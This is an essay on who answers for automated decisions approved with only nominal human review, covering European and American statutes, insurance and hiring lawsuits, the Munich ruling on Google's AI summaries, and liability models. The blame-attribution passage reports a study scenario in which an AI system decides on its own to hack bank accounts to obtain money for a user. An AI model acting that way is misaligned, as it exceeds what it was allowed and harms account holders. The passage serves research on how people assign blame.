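The Dutch court expected Uber to demonstrate that its review was real, and found against the company when it couldn't. Under the *Morgan* rulings, by contrast, American courts presume that an official considered the evidence and usually refuse to let anyone ask. The GDPR already requires organisations that handle personal data to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. Who bears the burden of proof matters most in cases like Colin's and Meera's, because the person affected has only the signature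 to go on while the employer has the logs.

European regulators had already described what a real review requires in guidelines issued in 2017 and revised in 2018. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Meera's and Colin's approvals would both fail, hers because she lacks the time to consider the data and his because he had the time but didn't consider it. The guidelines require that a reviewer actually assessed the case, while some other tests require only that they could have.

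### Three statutory tests

Newer statutes define real involvement in different ways and attach different consequences to it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22, effective February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The minister can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

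This establishes that a signature without real review doesn't make a decision human, but it leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The consequences are also milder than before, because Britain now permits most automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer that admits its reviews are nominal can therefore often keep using the system if it adds these safeguards.

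California's privacy regulator has more precise rules, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A human reviewer takes the technology outside this definition only if they know how to interpret and use its output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties.

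If a private landlord used software like the benefits office's, both Colin's and Meera's approvals would fail the second condition, so the landlord would have to notify tenants before using the software, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, but the appeal would help little if that reviewer also had only 72 seconds. The rules apply only to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

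The EU's AI Act sets requirements for both the AI system and the human reviewer's role, whether or not the review is genuine. It treats AI as high-risk in several listed areas, including decisions about public benefits, credit and recruitment. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

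| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must do | What the reviewer must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2025 Act | Not specified | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Not specified |
| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, the risk of automation bias, and how to interpret the output | Oversee the system during use | The output, by disregarding or reversing it, and the system's operation, by stopping it |

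The AI Act requires the most knowledge, but Article 14 mainly concerns what a system's design allows reviewers to do. The software in Colin's office could satisfy it, since he can read the file and reject the recommendation. Meera's office might breach Article 26, because a reviewer with 72 seconds arguably lacks the necessary support. Under the Act, reviewers should also remain aware of automation bias. But warnings did little to help clinicians in the chest X-ray experiments, which suggests that awareness is a weak protection without enough time and independent evidence.

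Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system in a listed area out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews the case.
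- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The last description resembles the argument that SCHUFA lost, that a score only prepares for someone else's decision. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Credit scores therefore remain high-risk, and software that evaluates whether tenants still live at their addresses probably does too. A tool that only sorts incoming letters by topic could qualify. The provider initially assesses whether its system qualifies and must document that assessment, so a regulator may not learn of a mistaken exemption until the system has caused harm.

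These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, European tenants and borrowers depend mainly on the GDPR to challenge an empty review.

### Insurance claims denied in batches

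American disputes over health insurance show what a court might do with records of review times. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for that diagnosis. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

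At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds and that the doctors did not open the patients' files. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them.

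Whether the doctors decided anything doesn't depend on whether PxDx counts as AI. Batch approval can be legitimate if somebody has properly examined the rule behind the batch. A doctor could spend a week deciding that a certain test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, and then apply that conclusion to 50 claims at once. That would be control in advance, like a commander's limits on a weapon. But the rule must have no exceptions, or someone must look for them. If state law or the insurance contract requires a doctor to assess each patient's case, even a good rule can't replace that assessment.

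Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 the federal judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. At that stage judges assume the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors worked. But the judge took seriously the argument that Cigna's plans promised a determination by a medical director, and that a doctor automatically approving an algorithm's output did not provide one.

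UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payments and overrode the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care, and that medical directors decide coverage under the government's criteria.

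The complaint alleges a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These reversals would show that at least 180 denials were wrong, but not that 90,000 were, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 99,800 patients who didn't appeal could also include many with good claims who were too ill to pursue them. A blind second reading of a random sample would give a far better estimate.

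Another allegation is more revealing about the reviewers. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for STAT in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. An employee under such a target may know the patient well and read every note, but has almost no freedom to act on what they learn. The target would make rejecting the prediction a pseudo-option, as it would be in Meera's office if a supervisor reversed every rejection.

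In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and good faith continue. UnitedHealth had written in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the judge could consider whether the company had kept that promise without ruling on whether each patient deserved more care. Organisations often describe their human review to reassure people, and a contract can make that description enforceable.

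California has gone further with the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny a health insurance claim for lack of medical necessity. The insurer's software may not base its determination solely on a group dataset and must take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances. The law names the formal decider, but applying it to a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would still require evidence of what that doctor considered.

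### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California tests whether a software supplier can be held responsible for decisions that its customers formally make. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday to screen applicants. Every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers control their own hiring decisions.

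In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' *agent*, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. According to the complaint, the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, so it did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria. The judge saw no reason to treat software differently from a human given the same task. Supplying a spreadsheet would not make a company an agent, because a spreadsheet plays no part in choosing between applicants.

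In both SCHUFA and Mobley's case against Workday, the court looked beyond the company that formally decided, but the American theory requires the employer to have delegated a function, not just relied heavily on a score. The theory also avoids the obstacle that *Staub* would present, because Mobley can argue that the software has a *disparate impact*, a disproportionate effect on a protected group, without proving that anyone at Workday was hostile to older applicants.

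In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's recommendation tools had turned down since September 2020. Workday told the court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during that period. The group could be very large, though nobody knows how many of the applicants were 40 or over or how many the tools affected. The judge ruled only that these applicants had enough in common to be notified and invited to join, and did not decide whether the software discriminates.

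Mobley says he received one of his rejections at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Few recruiters work at that hour, so the time is good evidence that nobody read the application. It is weaker evidence against Workday, because the employer could have set a fixed requirement, such as a particular licence, that rejected him automatically. To find out who decided, the court would need to see which criterion he failed and who chose it.

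## Who should answer when the approval was nominal

Even if a court finds out who chose the criterion used to reject Derek Mobley, it must still decide who should answer for the rejection. That could be the person who signed, the organisation that set the workload, or the company that developed the software. The law could also require someone to pay whenever a certain kind of harm occurs, regardless of who made the decision. These options lead to very different results in Meera's office.

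### A day of 400 files

At 72 seconds a file, Meera signs 50 an hour, or 400 a day, but could properly read only six an hour. Suppose that:

- 8 of the day's 400 recommendations to stop payments are wrong;
- 5 of the 8 files contain evidence of the mistake, such as a tenant's letter, and a careful reader would catch 4 of them;
- the other 3 mistakes come from merged records, which look consistent to anyone who reads the file;
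- each wrongful stoppage costs the tenant €2,000;
- a clerk costs the office €30 an hour.

If Meera signs everything unread, tenants lose €16,000 a day. The table shows what each party could do about it.

| Party | Measure | Cost | Wrongful stoppages prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meera | Reads 42 files and signs the other 358 in ten seconds each | None beyond her working day | 0.4 |
| Office | Pays enough clerks to read every file | €1,760 a day | 4 |
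| Developer | Matches records by date of birth as well as name | €60,000 once | 3 |

Meera could also refuse to sign anything she hasn't read. She would then finish 48 files a day and leave 352 unsigned. The office would keep paying about 345 people who no longer qualify, and would probably replace her.

### The person who signed

The case for holding the signer responsible is that they accepted the role. Meera takes a salary for approving stoppages, knows what her signature does, and is the last person who can prevent a mistake. If clerks were personally liable, more of them would refuse to sign files they hadn't read, and an office that couldn't find anyone willing to sign would have to lower its quota.

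The figures count against this. Meera can prevent about 5% of the damage by being careful while still meeting the quota. She earns less than €240 a day, so she could never pay for the other 95%. If she refused to sign and the office found a more compliant clerk, the tenants would be no better off.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people like Meera tend to be blamed anyway. Her term *moral crumple zone*, which critics applied to the test driver in Tempe, refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, by putting the blame on the nearest operator. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Other readings misled the operators into thinking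 there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation, where the rules contribute to it. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a crash results from a bad handover, the autopilot has still met its specification, so only the pilot is left to blame. Similarly, if the specification for the benefits software requires only that a clerk can reject each recommendation, the software can meet it when a decision is wrong, and only the clerk is left to blame.

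People in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. She objects that news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned the faulty sensors only near the end, though Airbus had already begun replacing them on other aircraft.

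Operators who have no sign of trouble may escape blame more easily. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered nothing. The manufacturer got the blame, partly because the technicians couldn't have known and partly because investigators had already traced the fault by the time the accidents became public. By analogy, a clerk misled by merged records is less likely to be blamed than Meera, whose file contained a letter she had no time to read. Elish writes about public perceptions, so her cases do not establish how a court would rule on either clerk.

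Critics can reply that excusing signers rewards inattention. If not having read the file were an excuse, a clerk who read it and misjudged the letter would be worse off than one who never looked. The excuse should therefore depend on whether the signer *could* have checked. Colin had ten minutes for each file, so he should answer for his approvals as if he had read the files. Meera should not have to answer for overlooking the letter, but it is fair to ask whether she told anyone the job was impossible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and warns lawmakers against making reviewers scapegoats.

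Meera may still be responsible for misleading people. If the form reads "reviewed and approved", she makes a false statement every 72 seconds. The office could add an "approved without review" option, so that managers, auditors and tenants would know nobody had checked the file. If managers refused to add it, that would be some evidence that they wanted the signature more than the review.

### How people divide blame between humans and AI

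Jurors and managers have their own intuitions about blame, which psychologists have begun to measure. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications. The team paired an employee with either an AI system or a colleague, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee). In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

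| Mistake | Employee is | Score when paired with AI | Score when paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information | Someone else | About 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that customers couldn't afford | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Participant | 56 | 45 |
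| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

The employee got more of the responsibility with an AI teammate in every comparison, by 7 to about 14 points, although participants in the first experiment still put slightly over half on the AI. Participants in the second experiment thought the human had more freedom to choose than the AI did, which seems to explain about 5 points of the average 12-point difference. The researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance.

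Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, instead told participants exactly who had decided what. In their story, an AI system obtains money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI system were each to blame, from 0 to 100, and the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
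|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Here the blame largely followed the decision to hack, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to hold the decider responsible. But the amount of blame also depended on whether the decider was a human or an AI. When the AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human's blame was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when the roles were reversed.

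How much participants blamed the user even depended on how the story described the machine. In another experiment the AI again chose the method, but the story presented it as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Participants also judged the user less harshly when the story mentioned a developer who had skipped safety tests.

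A fair rule can't make a user's guilt depend on how many parts of the software someone mentions. A rule that followed these ratings also wouldn't help the victims much, because the AI that scored 74 has no money to compensate them. Carro and Lagnado present their work as describing judgments, not recommending them. It still matters in court, because judges and juries often rely on common sense about causes. A lawyer defending a clerk therefore has good reason to describe the software and its developer in detail. Neither set of experiments included a person who approved something without reading it, so we don't know how people would judge Colin and Meera.

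### The organisation that set the workload

Meera's office set the quota, required a written justification for each rejection, and kept the money it would have spent on proper reviews. For €1,760 a day it could hire enough clerks to spare tenants €8,000 in losses, but it saves money by not hiring them as long as the tenants bear those losses. If the office had to compensate the tenants, hiring the clerks would be cheaper.

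In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) notes that a company is liable for what its human writers and agents do in its name. If it could avoid that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace them even when the AI did the job worse. After Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost.

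The main difficulty is that an organisation can be liable for things it couldn't have found out. Extra clerks would not help with the three merged records, and the office may not know how the software matches people. Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer, who studies the duties of care of those who have others use AI on their behalf, asks which precautions are possible and which of those are reasonable. She also considers reviewers who rely on AI too little. If an office disciplined clerks for every wrongful approval, they might reject correct recommendations to be safe.

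When the organisation pays compensation, the person who made the choice may also bear none of the cost. The manager who set the quota could have collected a bonus for it and changed jobs before the first tenant sued, and a public office would pay the tenant with taxpayers' money. Meera would be better off, but the manager would still need to answer to somebody, for example an internal inquiry or a professional body.

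### Effective control under Spanish and French law

As Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, explains, European victims typically have to show that they suffered harm, that someone was at fault, and that the fault caused the harm. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta has proposed how Spanish and French courts could apply such rules when a person signs a decision without controlling it. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) sets out her four conditions for effective control:

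- access to the relevant information;
- a functional understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

A court would ask whether the signer had this control and whether they used it. Colin had it but didn't use it. Meera had the file on her screen but no time to read it, so she had no real access to the information and no real chance to contradict the software. These conditions separate knowing the case from understanding the system, but otherwise resemble the ones Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The separation helps with merged records, because a clerk who read every page of the tenant's file would still lack effective control if nobody had explained that the software matched people by name.

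Silva Urdaneta treats traceability, meaning records of who did what, as evidence of control rather than as a fifth condition. This makes sense because a careful reviewer may leave no trace, and a complete log may record a review that was only nominal. Many cases still depend on records, however. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so a tenant who sues a year later may find that the office has deleted them. Silva Urdaneta would let courts consider the Act's oversight duties when deciding how careful someone should have been, but would not treat a breach alone as enough for liability.

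Her proposal also requires proof that the poor oversight made a difference. Where this is uncertain, courts can sometimes compensate the victim for a *loss of chance*, meaning the lost probability of a better outcome. A careful reader would catch four of the five mistakes that the files reveal. A tenant whose file reveals a mistake has therefore lost an 80% chance of keeping €2,000, worth €1,600. A tenant with merged records has lost no chance through the lack of reading time, because reading the file would not have revealed the mistake. That tenant would have to seek compensation from whoever was at fault for the matching rule.

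If the signer lacked control, the court would have to find out who controlled the technical, organisational and decision-making conditions that mattered, rather than automatically holding the employer or the developer liable. In Meera's office, the developer controlled the matching rule and the office controlled the quota. Tracing control is fairer than picking one of them in advance, but it leaves the tenant to investigate two organisations whose records they can't see.

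National rules on employers' liability could also change the result. If Meera worked for a private company in France, her employer would be liable for her faults however careful it had been, and she would generally not be personally liable for acts within her assigned task. A Spanish employer can escape liability by proving that it took all due care to prevent the harm, which would be hard with a quota of 50 files an hour. But an employer's liability for its staff normally requires an employee to have been at fault. If a court excused Meera because she had no control, the tenant might have to prove that the company itself was at fault for setting the quota.

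### The developer that shaped the recommendation

Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, points out that the developer's staff select the data, design how the system reaches decisions, and train, test and tune it. Whoever chose to match tenants by name alone caused three wrongful stoppages a day in Meera's office and probably further ones in every other office that bought the software. Correcting the rule would cost €60,000 and prevent €6,000 of losses a day in her office alone, so it would pay for itself in ten working days. The SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it, also supports holding the developer responsible.

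On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected a version of a defence that developers often use, that users are supposed to check the output (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. When someone searched for a publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested, the summary said the publisher was known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to other companies, although none of the cited web pages made that connection. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher.

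Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court gave three reasons for rejecting this:

1. People who make a false statement are still liable for it if readers could disprove it with more research. A newspaper is likewise answerable for a misleading headline that makes sense without the article.
2. The summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it.
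3. If users had to check every link, the summary would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

The third reason applies equally to the benefits software, whose savings depend on quick reviews. The court also noted that only Google could influence the algorithm and that Google could have compared the summary with its sources. Limiting Google's liability to obvious violations would have left the publisher without adequate protection, because the linked websites had never made the claims.

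Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the ruling's theory of liability unusual because the court held Google directly liable for the summary as its own statement. But the ruling is an interim order to stop repeating the claims. German law requires no fault for such an order, and the court awarded no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The comparison with a benefits office is also imperfect, because checking is Meera's job and search engine users have no such duty. A developer could argue that it sold the software on the condition that a clerk would review each case. That argument is weaker if the developer knew, or advertised, that one clerk could get through 400 files a day.

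California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, and has applied since January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

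The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Defendants may still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and may present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the benefits office were in California, the developer could still blame Meera, though not the software. Whether she ends up in a moral crumple zone depends on how closely the court examines her working conditions.

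A developer can fairly object that it doesn't run its customers' offices. It didn't set Meera's quota, and a careful reader would have caught half of the day's mistakes. Heavy liability might also drive useful products off the market. Schneier thinks the Munich ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries if it stands, because tests found mistakes in about 10% of them. The court said Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

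### Strict and shared liability

All of these answers require someone to investigate who controlled what. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, avoids much of that work. The most important new example is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable if a defect causes certain kinds of damage. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can presume the defect or the link if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right.

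Suppose a patient is injured because the stroke program missed bleeding in the brain and the physician on the night shift approved the drug without looking at the scan. If the program was defective, its manufacturer owes the patient full compensation, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party contributed to the harm. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can then settle their shares among themselves. In Benavides v. Tesla, by contrast, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because the jury assigned the rest of the fault to the driver.

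The manufacturer could still argue that the program was not defective because its instructions told physicians to check every scan. Courts must consider both those instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If it is foreseeable that a tired physician will rely on an all-clear, a warning in the manual may not be enough.

The directive would do little for Meera's tenant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial losses such as missed housing payments. It also doesn't make an organisation liable merely for using a product, so the office's quota is outside its scope. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

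*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. If the law made the benefits office that operator, the tenant would know whom to sue without finding out how the software matched records. The office would initially owe €16,000 a day, so it would have good reason to hire more clerks and to insist that the developer correct the matching rule. Together, these changes would prevent seven of the eight wrongful stoppages.

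One tenant a day would still lose €2,000 because a careful clerk misread a file. Strict liability would make the office pay this tenant, who might get nothing under a fault-based rule. It can therefore compensate victims even where there is a responsibility gap. If the developer were liable instead, it would correct the matching rule. It couldn't hire clerks for its customers, but it could charge more to offices that allow only 72 seconds per file, or refuse to sell to them.

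The arrangement could backfire if it covered only decisions made with AI. Suppose clerks working without software wrongly stopped 16 payments a day. The office would pay for those mistakes only when a clerk was at fault, but it would pay for every mistake made with the software. The less accurate method might therefore cost the office less. Legislators could avoid this by applying the same rule to every wrongful stoppage, whether or not the office used software.

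A more basic objection is that paying the tenant doesn't explain the mistake. An insurer could send the tenant €2,000 without anyone finding out that the software had confused two people, and the same mistake could recur the following week. A strict liability rule would have to require the office to investigate each claim if the tenant is to get an explanation as well as money, and to tell the tenant what the reviewer saw, how long they had, and who set the time limit.
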